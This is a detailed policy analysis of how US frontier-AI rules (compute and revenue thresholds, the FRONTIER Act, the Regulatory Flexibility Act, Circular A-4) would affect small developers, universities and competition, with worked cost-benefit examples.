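The European Commission chose a compromise in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models. A company that modifies another's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the model in this example, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, or roughly $47 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A similar clause in the FRONTIER Act would exempt almost every startup that adapts published weights, while still covering the two companies that split a training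 run.

### Universities

According to Gluck, New York exempts universities only "to the extent they engage in academic research". A university that sold access to its model, or a company its professors founded, probably couldn't rely on this exemption.

The definitions in the July FRONTIER Act have no such exemption. A frontier developer can be any entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which could easily include a university. A university that trained a model above 10^26 would therefore probably fall in the lowest tier.

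California's law could be harsher in this unlikely case, because it has no academic exemption and its revenue test isn't limited to revenue from AI. A large private university collects far more than $500 million a year in tuition, research grants and hospital bills. If it trained one model above 10^26 operations, it could immediately count as a large frontier developer, while a startup with the same model and $400 million in sales would not. The revenue test in Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting only "AI-derived revenue".

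Fine-tuning is a more realistic worry for academics. A doctoral student who retrained a published frontier model could turn the university into a frontier developer under the broad reading of the federal definition. The university would then have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not need to file a model report unless it released the model. Publishing the retrained weights alongside a paper would count as a release, which is a nuisance for researchers whose journals expect them to share their materials.

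An academic exemption that covered published weights would be hard to justify, because a criminal can use a dangerous model just as easily if a university released it.

### France's 50-employee threshold

The best-known evidence on firms that stay small to avoid a rule comes from France, where many labour laws apply only to companies with 50 or more employees. These companies must, for example, set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016) and found far more with 49 employees than with 50.

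"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees cost those firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. It puts the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, mainly because wages didn't fall enough to offset the cost and some people lost work. With fully flexible wages, the loss would have been 1.3%. Workers lost the most, followed by large firms, while small firms gained because they escaped the cost and faced weaker competition.

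Some of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and Vladimir Pecheu argued in a 2022 policy brief that many had under-reported their staff. Under-reporting would make the economic loss smaller, but it is a concern for AI regulators, who depend on developers to report how much computing they used.

The French percentages describe a whole economy of ordinary firms, so they don't apply to frontier AI. But frontier developers also have an incentive to stay below a size threshold, and its strength depends on how much they lose by crossing it.

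For a developer like Lab B, the loss is only about $5 million a year. Lab B might delay a product launch by a few months to put off its first audit, but its investors are funding rapid growth and would be unlikely to let it stay small to save so little.

The incentive to stay below the threshold would be much stronger if developers above it needed a licence. In the earlier example, a licence reduced the value of a startup's $500 million model to $300 million. The startup would do better to train a model worth $350 million that stayed just below the compute threshold. Compute is also easier to control than revenue, because a developer can stop a training run at any point. So a licensing rule with an exemption could produce a cluster of startups just behind the frontier, leaving incumbents with less competition at the frontier.

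Some startups would respond to a computing threshold by building more capable models with less computing. This would help competition, but the rule would then exempt models it was meant to cover.

### The dispute over 10^25

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The next day, David Sacks attacked the bill's compute threshold on X, asking, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He conceded that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

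Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had appealed for federal legislation, and argued that better-funded labs could absorb the costs of such a rule more easily than small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the proposed threshold at about one-hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

Sacks is right that 10^25 operations is no longer much. A training run of that size costs about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, the same run would cost about $1.2 million after five years, which many startups could afford. A fixed compute threshold with no other test would gradually cover companies that nobody thinks of as frontier developers.

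The money tests in Anthropic's June framework would prevent most of this. A startup with a $7 million training run and $20 million in revenue would have no duties. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the October draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Sacks's charge is wrong for ordinary startups if the draft kept the money tests, but largely right if it dropped them.

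The claim is partly right even with the money tests. A fast-growing company that sells coding software might pass $500 million in revenue while using a model it adapted from published weights. If the computing used to train those weights counted as its own, the company would have the same duties as Anthropic, even though it had never tried to build a frontier model. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, since very few startups earn $500 million a year.

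The hundredfold gap is also misleading. Kaplan disclosed that some of the world's best models used fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

Safety advocates had nearly the opposite complaint, that the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act because outside evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's language on state law and has said other parts could be improved.

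A cheap audit would lower costs for a challenger such as Lab B. But it would do less to win over cautious customers, who would have no more reason to trust the audit than to trust the startup.

### Thresholds that can only rise

Compute thresholds go out of date in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can reach a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. As training methods improve, developers can build a dangerous model with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary consider both trends, along with inflation and training costs, but would allow only increases.

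If Nesov's guess of a threefold gain from 2026 methods is right, the threshold would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 to keep covering models of the same capability.

The restriction helps newcomers. A startup planning a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations can tell its investors that no regulator can bring it under the Act by changing the compute threshold. The Under Secretary could also help Lab B by raising the spending threshold from $1 billion to $2 billion, if the developers this exempted posed no catastrophic risk. That relief might be slow, because the bill requires a review only every two years and a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after the final rule.

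The alternatives give startups less certainty. Anthropic's framework calls for an agency to review the criteria at least once a year and does not rule out lowering them. It also suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on computing power. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

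### Small developers that could do great harm

The main objection to size tiers is that a small developer's model could kill as many people as a large one's. In the liability example, a $2 million safeguard would halve the $10 million in harm the startup is expected to cause each year. Exempting the startup from a rule requiring the safeguard would save it $2 million but cost everyone else $5 million. The exemption would also remove the rule where liability is weakest.

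An exemption might still be worthwhile if the $2 million would force the startup to close. Suppose the startup's model is worth V a year to society, after ordinary costs. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Yearly net benefit to society |
|---|---|
| Require the safeguard, and the startup closes | 0 |
| Exempt the startup | V − $10 million |
| Pay for the safeguard with public money | V − $7 million |

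The exemption is better than closure if V is more than $10 million, but publicly funding the safeguard is always $3 million better than the exemption. This leaves out the cost of raising taxes, which would have to be very high to change the result. When a safeguard is worth its cost, free public testing or a grant is a better way to help a small developer than an exemption.

The same calculation can justify exempting small developers from paperwork. If a report would cost a small developer $200,000 and prevent only $50,000 of expected harm, it isn't worth the cost, whoever pays.

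Small developers also often pose less risk than these figures assume. Most are behind the frontier, so their models add little to what a criminal could already download, and a hosted model with few users offers fewer chances for misuse. Neither point applies to a small developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model, since anyone could then copy them, or to one whose security is too weak to prevent their theft.

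A tier based on capability would separate these cases better than one based on money, but the startup would have to pay for testing before it could learn that it was exempt. A developer knows its revenue and planned computing in advance, at almost no cost. An agency could use a compute threshold to decide which models to look at, give each a short screening test at public expense, and require the full programme only from developers whose models failed, whatever their revenue.

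## What does the Regulatory Flexibility Act require, and whom would it protect?

The Regulatory Flexibility Act (RFA) requires a federal agency to study how a proposed rule would affect small businesses, small nonprofits and small local governments. Congress passed it in 1980 after finding that agencies were writing rules for large organisations and applying them unchanged to small ones. Congress also found that this had harmed competition and that unnecessary regulations create barriers to entry, according to the text reproduced in the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*.

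According to ACUS's *Regulatory Flexibility Act*, a federal guide to administrative law, the Act applies when an agency must publish a proposed rule for public comment. It would normally apply if the Commerce Department issued a licensing, testing or disclosure rule. It wouldn't apply to liability that Congress or the courts imposed, or to duties that Congress wrote into a statute such as the FRONTIER Act. It also doesn't apply to orders against a single company. When the White House chose who could use GPT-5.6 in June 2026, nobody had to analyse how such controls might affect small developers.

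### Who counts as small

A small business under the RFA is normally one that meets the Small Business Administration's (SBA) standards. It must be independently owned and operated, not dominate its field, and stay below its industry's limit on revenue or staff. According to Mayer Brown's *SBA Proposes Major Overhaul of Small Business Size Standards for Federal Contracts* (2026), the current limit for a software publisher is $47 million in average yearly revenue. For a company doing research in engineering or the physical sciences, it is 1,000 employees.

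Neither limit depends on how much money a company has raised from investors. Suppose a lab has 60 employees, has raised $2 billion and sells nothing. It counts as small if classified as a research company, since it is far below that limit. It might not count as small as a software publisher, because SBA counts interest as revenue, and $2 billion in the bank at 4% earns $80 million a year. A lab without a product looks more like a research company, so it would probably qualify as small, even though it could pay for more than 25 training runs of 10^26 operations at the price Heim and Koessler give.

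Whether the lab counts as small can depend on who owns it. *Learn About the Regulatory Flexibility Act*, a guide from the Environmental Protection Agency, says that SBA treats a parent company and all its affiliates as one firm, so the lab wouldn't be small if Google controlled it.

The Act counts a nonprofit as small, whatever its revenue or staff size, if it is independently owned and operated and doesn't dominate its field. The Allen Institute for AI would probably qualify, though someone could argue that it dominates the narrow field of nonprofit language models. Read literally, the definition also covers a private university such as Stanford, whose endowment is worth tens of billions of dollars, because no single university dominates higher education.

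The Act probably doesn't protect most state universities, because they are part of a state government. The only governments it protects are those of cities, counties, school districts and similar areas with fewer than 50,000 people, and EPA confirms that states don't count. An agency might therefore have to consider the burden on Stanford but not on the University of California, Berkeley.

| | What decides it | Small today? | Under SBA's 2026 proposal |
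|---|---|---|---|
| 60-person lab with $2 billion | Staff or revenue, depending on industry | Probably | Yes |
| Nonprofit open-weight group | Independence and lack of dominance | Probably | No change |
| Private university | Independence and lack of dominance | Probably | No change |
| State university | Type of government | No | No change |

On 20 August 2026, SBA (2026) proposed new standards that it expects would classify more than 110,000 additional firms as small businesses. The limit for software publishers would change from $47 million in revenue to 3,600 employees, and the limit for research companies would rise to 2,800 employees. The 60-person lab would then count as small in either category, and a developer with 3,000 staff and several billion dollars in sales might also count as small if it were classed as a software publisher.

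*What SBA's New Size Standards Could Mean for Small Businesses* (CSIS, 2026) notes that SBA decided against a major simplification in 2004 because some firms have very high revenue and few staff. AI developers could easily fit that description. *SBA faces blowback over plan to redefine small business* (Reosti, 2026) reported in late September that SBA had extended the comment period after criticism from smaller firms and Democratic lawmakers. The current standards apply until SBA issues a final rule, which it doesn't appear to have done.

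An agency that finds these definitions unsuitable can write its own after taking public comments. To redefine "small business", it must also consult the SBA's Office of Advocacy, which represents small firms within the federal government. Commerce could, for example, define a small AI developer as one that spends less than $100 million a year on AI. That definition would exclude most labs with billions of dollars but still cover startups that adapt published models.

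### Certifying that a rule won't matter much

An agency can avoid the full analysis if its head certifies that the rule won't have "a significant economic impact on a substantial number of small entities". The agency must publish the certification and its factual basis, and send both to the Office of Advocacy's chief counsel.

The Act doesn't define "significant" or "substantial". In 2001, GAO's *Regulatory Flexibility Act* warned that no one had the authority to define the terms for the whole government, so agencies had made up their own definitions. Some compare a rule's cost with a firm's revenue. EPA, for instance, often looks at whether the cost exceeds 1% or 3% of revenue. By that measure, the $30,000 to $200,000 estimated earlier for a small developer's disclosures would be significant for a startup earning $1 million a year but not for one earning $40 million. The percentage can't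 be calculated for a lab with no revenue.

"Substantial number" is just as hard to apply in an industry with so few firms. If a rule covers 15 developers, including the industry's only two small ones, those two are 13% of the developers covered and 100% of the industry's small developers. An agency could defend using either figure, and would probably choose 13% if it wanted to certify the rule.

### What the analysis has to contain

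Without a certification, the agency must publish an initial analysis alongside the proposed rule. The analysis estimates how many small entities the rule would cover, describes the paperwork and the professional skills required, and identifies overlapping federal rules. The Act doesn't require the analysis to list overlapping state laws, although laws in California, New York and Illinois are the main source of duplication for frontier developers.

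The most useful part is the list of alternatives that would cost small entities less while still achieving the statute's aims. The Act names four kinds. For an audit rule, these could be:

- giving small developers an extra year to find an auditor
- letting them file a shorter report
- setting a goal, such as keeping weights secure, and letting them choose how to meet it
- exempting them from all or part of the rule.

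When the agency issues the final rule, it must publish a second analysis. The analysis must respond to the public comments and to anything the chief counsel filed, and explain what the agency did to reduce the burden on small entities and why it rejected each of the other significant alternatives. The agency can describe effects in words if it can't quantify them reliably.

The Act doesn't require the agency to choose the cheapest alternative. If quarterly reports cost a startup $40,000 a year and annual ones cost $10,000, the agency can still require quarterly reports, as long as it considers annual ones and explains why they wouldn't be good enough. In *National Telephone Cooperative Association v. FCC* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., described the Act's requirements as purely procedural.

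Before publishing an initial analysis, EPA, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration must each convene a panel that seeks advice from representatives of small entities. The Department of Energy, which would run the testing programme in S. 2938, and the Department of Commerce don't have to convene a panel. They only have to give small entities a reasonable chance to take part, for instance by notifying them directly or holding a hearing.

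Commerce could convene a panel voluntarily, but the FRONTIER Act's deadline would make this difficult. The RFA allows 15 days to choose the representatives and 60 days for the panel to report, which would take 75 of the Under Secretary's 180 days before the public saw a proposal.

In an emergency, an agency can waive the initial analysis and put off the final one for up to 180 days. If it hasn't finished the final analysis by then, the rule lapses.

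### Going to court

A small entity harmed by a final rule can challenge the certification or the final analysis within a year, but not the initial analysis on its own. The court can send the rule back to the agency and suspend enforcement against small entities, unless it finds that continued enforcement is in the public interest. A court could easily make that finding for a rule meant to prevent mass deaths.

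The Commerce Department has lost such a case. In 1997 it cut the commercial catch limits for large coastal sharks in the Atlantic by half and certified that this wouldn't significantly affect many small businesses. In *Southern Offshore Fishing Association v. Daley* (1998), a federal court in Florida found the certification and the later analysis inadequate. It ordered the department to reconsider the limits' economic effects and possible alternatives, but it upheld the limits under fisheries law, and the fishing businesses had to obey them in the meantime.

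A frontier startup would probably have more money for a lawsuit than a shark fisherman, but it might be more reluctant to sue because the officials it sued would also decide whether its incident reports were late.

### Commerce's 2024 reporting proposal

The best precedent is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It was a disclosure mandate, although the reports would have gone to the government in confidence.

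The rule would have applied to anyone in the United States who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or who acquired a computing cluster with fast enough connections between its machines and a capacity of more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need roughly 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips at their rated 16-bit speed. A developer would have had to email BIS every quarter about activities planned for the next six months, then answer BIS's questions about its training, security and safety tests within 30 days. After its last covered activity, it would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

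BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the survey would take respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or about $49,000 each at the consultants' rate used earlier.

Commerce certified that the rule wouldn't significantly affect a substantial number of small entities. It argued that exceeding the thresholds takes vast computing power, which small entities don't usually have, and that all the companies concerned were "well-resourced technology companies".

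The conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was flawed. SBA's standards measure revenue or staff, and a company can have a lot of computing power but little revenue and few employees, like the 60-person lab. The notice gave no figures for the companies' revenue or staff. It also described a small business as one with up to $47 million in revenue and 1,500 employees, which are the highest limits in SBA's table for any industry.

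Commerce then chose computing infrastructure, which includes data processing and web hosting, as the most suitable industry. A company that trains models could reasonably argue that it belongs in software or research instead. Under the research standard, the 60-person lab would easily qualify as small.

Even if Commerce had counted that lab, it could have argued that one company isn't a substantial number and that $49,000 isn't significant for a company with $2 billion. A better certification would have made that argument openly. The proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include academic institutions, but the certification didn't discuss universities separately.

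### The objections, and what became of the rule

The business groups that responded worried about how often companies would have to report. CCIA (2024), which represents large technology companies, called the quarterly schedule too burdensome, and SIIA (2024), a software industry group, raised similar concerns. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) recommended annual reports. That would have reduced the time developers spent reporting, though probably by less than three-quarters, because the quarterly notice was only an email and most of the work was answering the questions that followed.

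Others were concerned about open-source developers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that the rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately, because they don't fit traditional ideas of ownership. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), which published the same comments, asked BIS to adjust reporting for open-source models. Mozilla (2024), which develops the open-source Firefox browser, emphasized that open source lets smaller companies compete with large ones.

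The point about ownership applies well to a project run by volunteers but less well to a training run of 10^26 operations, because someone has to sign a contract for about $70 million of computing.

The rule relied on an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce doesn't appear to have issued a final rule, so no court has decided whether Commerce's reasoning about small entities was good enough. The rule also relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry, so a later administration could try again without waiting for Congress.

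### Companies that don't exist yet

In an RFA analysis, the agency counts the small entities to which a rule will apply. A startup that investors decline to fund because of the rule isn't counted, and it can't submit comments or sue. Congress mentioned "potential entrepreneurs" in its findings but gave them no role in the procedure.

In 2024, the Commerce Department acknowledged that more developers would cross the thresholds over the next few years, and said it could update the thresholds, which might limit the number. It didn't estimate how many more developers would cross them or how many of those would be small.

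The Act allows an agency to make such an estimate, for instance by asking investors how a six-month licensing delay would affect the projects they fund. It also requires agencies to review rules with significant effects on small entities, but gives them ten years to do so. If computing became 30% cheaper each year, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $2 million by then instead of $70 million, and the rule could cover very different companies.

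### Startups that use somebody else's model

A startup that builds legal software on Amazon's Ergo may never train a large model. If a licensing rule led Amazon to stop publishing weights, the startup could lose its main input. An agency could leave this loss out of its Regulatory Flexibility Act analysis because the rule would regulate Amazon, not the startup.

The limit comes from *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1985. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had changed its rules so that electric utilities could charge customers for some of the cost of power plants still under construction. It certified that the rule wouldn't significantly affect many small entities, since almost none of the utilities it regulated were small. Small wholesale customers of those utilities argued that the commission should have considered the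 higher prices they would pay. But the court held that an agency needs to consider only the small entities that its rule directly regulates.

This limit has a practical justification, since almost every rule changes prices somewhere and an agency that had to trace the effects on every small customer might never finish. But it excludes much of the possible harm from a frontier rule, because far more startups use frontier models than train them. It also excludes academic labs that need published weights for their research. Circular A-4 covers a wider range of costs.

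Smaller companies count as directly regulated if the rule itself gives them duties. In *Aeronautical Repair Station Association v. FAA* (2007), the same court considered a rule that required drug and alcohol tests for people who worked on aircraft, including employees of an airline's contractors. The Federal Aviation Administration argued that it was regulating only the airlines. The court held that the rule directly regulated the contractors too, so the agency had to analyse the effects on small ones. Similarly, a frontier rule would directly regulate small deployers if it required every company that deployed a covered model to report incidents.

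### When the threshold keeps small firms out

An agency can set a threshold that no small entity meets, certify that the rule won't affect small entities, and skip the regulatory flexibility analysis. The Commerce Department did roughly this in 2024. This can look like a loophole, because the agency never has to compare different thresholds or consider the companies just above its chosen threshold.

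The obvious reply is that such a threshold serves the Act's purpose. Congress wanted agencies to fit their requirements to the scale of the organisations they regulate, and it listed exemptions among the alternatives agencies should discuss. If a rule exempts small developers, analysing its effects on them would waste officials' time.

This reply is convincing when the threshold separates small developers from large ones. A revenue threshold of $500 million, such as California's, does this fairly well, but a company with few staff and no sales can cross a compute threshold. The RFA also doesn't protect a mid-sized developer that is too big to be a small entity but much smaller than Google, although the American evidence on compliance costs suggests that mid-sized firms often bear the heaviest burden.

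### How the Act would apply to the FRONTIER Act's regulations

The July bill would require three sets of regulations, and the RFA could matter for all of them.

The minimum contents of safety frameworks could affect small entities even though they would apply only to "large" developers, because the bill's definition of large overlaps with SBA's definition of small. Lab B in the earlier example, which earns an average of $20 million a year, is a large developer under the bill. With fewer than 1,000 employees, it could also be a small research company under SBA's standards. The Under Secretary therefore might not be able to certify that no small entity was affected.

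The rules for licensing outside assessors could affect more small entities, because many applicants would probably be small firms or nonprofits that the rules would regulate directly. An analysis might show that an expensive licence application would deter the specialists that new developers need. A cheaper application could also help those developers by bringing more assessors into the market.

The criteria for modified models could affect the most small businesses. Under the broader reading of the bill's definition of a frontier developer, hundreds of startups that adapt published models might have to file reports. Those reports could cost more than the projects, so the Under Secretary would find it hard to certify that the effect was insignificant. An initial analysis would have to consider cheaper alternatives, such as letting a startup cite the original developer's tests or not requiring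 a new report after a minor change.

The Under Secretary could reply that Congress created the reporting duty and the regulations merely filled in details. This argument is stronger when a statute leaves the agency no choice. This bill would let the Under Secretary choose the criteria, so there would be a choice to analyse.

### Proposals to strengthen the Act

Members of Congress have been trying for years to close some of these gaps. An older bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Regulatory Flexibility Act*, would have required the chief counsel for advocacy to write rules on how agencies comply with the Act. Those rules might have settled what "significant" means. The bill would also have required agencies to use small-business panels more often.

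The Prove It Act, introduced in 2025, would do more to protect startups that use other companies' models. It would make agencies consider reasonably foreseeable indirect costs, largely reversing *Mid-Tex*, and would let small businesses ask the Office of Advocacy to review a certification. It doesn't appear to have become law, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress acts first. If a later Congress passed something similar, an agency proposing to license frontier models would have to consider how small companies would be affected if those models were delayed or their developers stopped publishing weights.

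## How does Circular A-4 count lost competition, and could it change the ranking?

Under Circular A-4, an agency estimates what a rule costs society as a whole, so it can count losses that the Regulatory Flexibility Act leaves out. These include the loss of a startup that investors never fund, and the higher price a law firm pays for a model because fewer companies sell one. But the agency can't add up everything these companies lose, because others gain some of it.

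### What OMB wrote in 2003

In the 2003 circular, OMB discusses market power, a seller's ability to keep prices above the competitive level, mainly as a reason to regulate. OMB also recognises that government can create market power, and says agencies should generally avoid rules that increase it for selected companies.

OMB's presumption against certain types of regulation matters more for licensing. An agency needs especially strong evidence to justify price controls or production quotas in competitive markets, or "controls on entry into employment or production". OMB makes an exception for entry controls that are indispensable to protecting health and safety, such as the tests that commercial pilots must pass. A frontier AI licence is a control on entry, so an agency proposing one would have to show that it was indispensable, presumably by explaining why mandatory testing without a power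 to refuse approval wouldn't be enough. Disclosure mandates and testing mandates with no pass mark don't face this extra burden.

If a rule restricts supply and prices rise, the extra money that buyers pay goes to sellers. OMB calls this a transfer, because it moves money from one group to another without changing society's total resources. Agencies should leave transfers out of total costs and describe them separately, and OMB gives monopoly profits as an example. The cost to society is the net loss to buyers and sellers together. However, money that moves from Americans to foreigners counts as a cost, and money that moves the other way counts as a benefit.

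OMB accepts that agencies can't put a dollar value on every effect. For example, permit requirements can stop factories from changing their products or adopting new methods, and the cost may be large but very hard to estimate. An agency should describe such effects and explain which ones matter most. OMB also warns that slow approvals can hold back innovation. So under the 2003 text, an agency can count most of the competitive harm from a frontier rule, but it gets very little guidance on how.

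### What OMB added in 2023

In a separate section on market power, OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) said agencies should generally account for any change in market power that a rule caused, including effects on prices, quality and incentives to innovate. It also told them to consider the regulated industry's suppliers and customers. One example that closely fits frontier AI is licensing meant to increase safety. Such licensing may act as a barrier to entry and let incumbents charge more, so the agency should ask whether the safety benefits outweigh buyers' losses, and whether another option would allow more competition and do better overall.

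This section first appeared in the April 2023 draft (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The final version applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 until OMB rescinded it in February 2025, so agencies had less than a year to use it.

The 2023 version also let agencies either leave out both sides of a transfer or count the same sum as a benefit to one group and a cost to the other. Net benefits are the same either way, but counting only one side would be a mistake. OMB added that sales moving from one business to another are roughly a transfer. If a startup closes and Google picks up its customers, the startup's lost sales aren't a cost to society unless Google serves those customers less efficiently or less safely.

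The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews rules, published separate guidance on competition in the same year (listed on OIRA's *Modernizing Regulatory Review* page). According to Heather (2023), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, OIRA asked agencies to consider whether a rule would change the number or range of competitors, change the cost of entering or leaving the market, or weaken companies' incentives to compete. OIRA also suggested setting general performance standards, since detailed technical requirements can entrench incumbents. Heather mostly welcomed the guidance but objected that it ignored the combined burden of overlapping rules, which is a fair worry for a developer that already has to comply with three states' rules.

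It isn't clear whether this guidance is still in force. The White House order that revoked the 2023 circular also revoked its "accompanying appendices, guidelines, and documents", and it is debatable whether that includes this guidance, which was issued slightly earlier. An agency can still ask the same questions, since nothing in the 2003 text prevents it.

### The April 2025 order on anti-competitive rules

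President Trump's *Executive Order 14267* (2025), issued on 9 April, required agency heads to review their existing regulations for harm to competition. They had to list rules in six categories, including those that create "unnecessary barriers to entry" and those that create licensing requirements that "unduly limit competition". Each agency had 70 days to send its list to the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Attorney General, with a recommendation on whether to repeal or change each rule. The chairman then had 90 days to send OMB a combined list. The Justice Department had launched an Anticompetitive Regulations Task Force shortly before the order, according to King & Spalding's *Executive Order Continues Focuses on Anticompetitive Regulations* (2025).

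The order set up a single review of existing rules, so it wouldn't directly apply to a new frontier rule. It gives no method for measuring lost competition. Its main relevance is political, because an agency proposing to license AI models would be asking the administration to approve the kind of rule it had told agencies to look for. The order's use of "unnecessary" and "unduly" could still allow a licence that safety requires.

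Competition can also affect how much analysis an agency has to do. A rule normally needs a full regulatory impact analysis if its effects on the economy reach $100 million a year, but the federal guide *Regulatory Impact Analysis* explains that a rule that materially harms competition can need one too. So if a rule kept out the only serious challengers, an agency couldn't skip the analysis just because the rule's paperwork cost little.

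### Higher profits, lost sales and lost innovation

Suppose buyers spend $200 billion a year on frontier models, and a rule that keeps out new developers raises prices by 5%. Buyers who keep buying the same amount pay about $10 billion more a year, which developers receive as higher profits. This is a transfer, so the agency reports it but doesn't include it in the rule's cost.

The price rise also reduces purchases. The size of the drop depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price. If the elasticity is 1, the 5% price rise cuts purchases by 5%, or $10 billion at the old prices. Buyers valued those purchases at between the old price and the new one, so on average they lose half of the 5% increase, which is 2.5% of $10 billion, or $0.25 billion. Nobody gains this money. Economists call it deadweight loss, the value of trades that no longer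 happen because prices are higher.

For a small price rise x, yearly spending S and elasticity e:

deadweight loss ≈ ½ × e × x² × S

Because x is squared, doubling the price rise quadruples the loss, and a small price rise does little damage by this measure. Here the deadweight loss is only a fortieth of the transfer, so mistaking the transfer for the loss would overstate the loss by a factor of 40.

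The third effect is lost innovation, which doesn't follow from the price rise. Suppose a rule deters one serious challenger a year, and each had a one-in-ten chance of producing an advance with a net value to society of $10 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. An agency could perhaps estimate how many challengers the rule deters, but it would have very little basis for estimating their chance of success or the value of an advance.

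### An illustrative ranking

This example compares the four options using invented figures. L is the expected yearly harm from frontier models without a new rule. It is set at $20 billion, which is equivalent to a 0.2% yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Spending is $200 billion a year and the elasticity is 1. The spending figure is plausible, since Anthropic's revenue alone was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026.

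Testing raises prices by 2% and licensing by 5%. For simplicity, disclosure and liability are assumed not to affect competition, though liability could easily affect it if insurance were compulsory.

| Billions of dollars a year | Disclosure | Liability | Testing | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm averted | 5% | 8% | 15% | 20% |
| Value of harm averted | 1.00 | 1.60 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
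| Direct cost | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Net benefit before lost competition | 0.95 | 1.30 | 2.60 | 3.20 |
| Deadweight loss | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Net benefit after deadweight loss | 0.95 | 1.30 | 2.56 | 2.95 |
| Lost innovation | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Net benefit after all losses | 0.95 | 1.30 | 2.16 | 1.95 |

Licensing leads both before and after the agency subtracts deadweight loss. Counting lost innovation then puts testing ahead by $0.21 billion. So in this example competition changes the ranking, but only through lost innovation, the effect that is hardest to measure.

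If the agency had wrongly counted the transfers as costs, it would have subtracted another $4 billion from testing and $10 billion from licensing. Both rules would then have seemed to do more harm than good, and liability would have ranked first.

### How large would the harm have to be?

Compared with testing, licensing averts an extra 5% of L but costs an extra $1.21 billion: $0.40 billion in direct costs, $0.21 billion in deadweight loss and $0.60 billion in lost innovation. The two options are equal when L is $24.2 billion, since 5% of that is $1.21 billion, and licensing leads again when L is larger.

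Repeating the calculation for each pair of options gives the leader at any level of expected harm.

| Expected yearly harm | Leader if the agency ignores lost competition | Leader if it counts lost competition |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $3.5 billion | Disclosure | Disclosure |
| $3.5 billion to about $8 billion | Testing | Disclosure |
| About $8 billion to $24.2 billion | Licensing | Testing |
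| Above $24.2 billion | Licensing | Licensing |

Lost competition therefore matters most when the expected harm is moderate. If frontier models are expected to do $100 billion of harm a year, $1 billion or $2 billion of lost innovation hardly affects which rule is best.

Nobody can estimate L well enough to say which row applies. For a $10 trillion disaster, the difference between $20 billion and $24.2 billion corresponds to a yearly chance of 0.2% versus 0.242%, and experts on AI risk disagree about that chance by far more.

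The agency should also use the average value of L, rather than the most likely one, to find the option with the highest expected net benefit, because net benefits in this example rise in a straight line with L. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that L is $10 billion and a 10% chance that it is $200 billion. Testing beats licensing if L is $10 billion. But the average is $29 billion, and at that figure licensing has a net benefit of $3.75 billion, compared with $3.51 billion for testing. A small chance of an enormous disaster can therefore decide the ranking, even when the most likely outcome favours a lighter rule.

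### The weak points in the competition figures

If testing still raised prices by 2% but licensing raised them by 8%, licensing would cause $0.64 billion in deadweight loss and lose its lead, even before the agency counted any lost innovation. An elasticity of 2.9 would have about the same effect with the original price rises.

The formula also assumes that, before the rule, the price equaled the cost of serving one more customer. This is doubtful for AI, since a developer also has to recover the cost of training. If 10% of the price was already profit over running costs, each lost sale loses that 10% too. That adds $0.4 billion to testing's cost and $1.0 billion to licensing's, which is enough to put testing ahead even with no lost innovation. When lost profit and lost innovation are both counted, testing's net benefit is $1.76 billion. Licensing's is $0.95 billion, which is below liability's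 and level with disclosure's.

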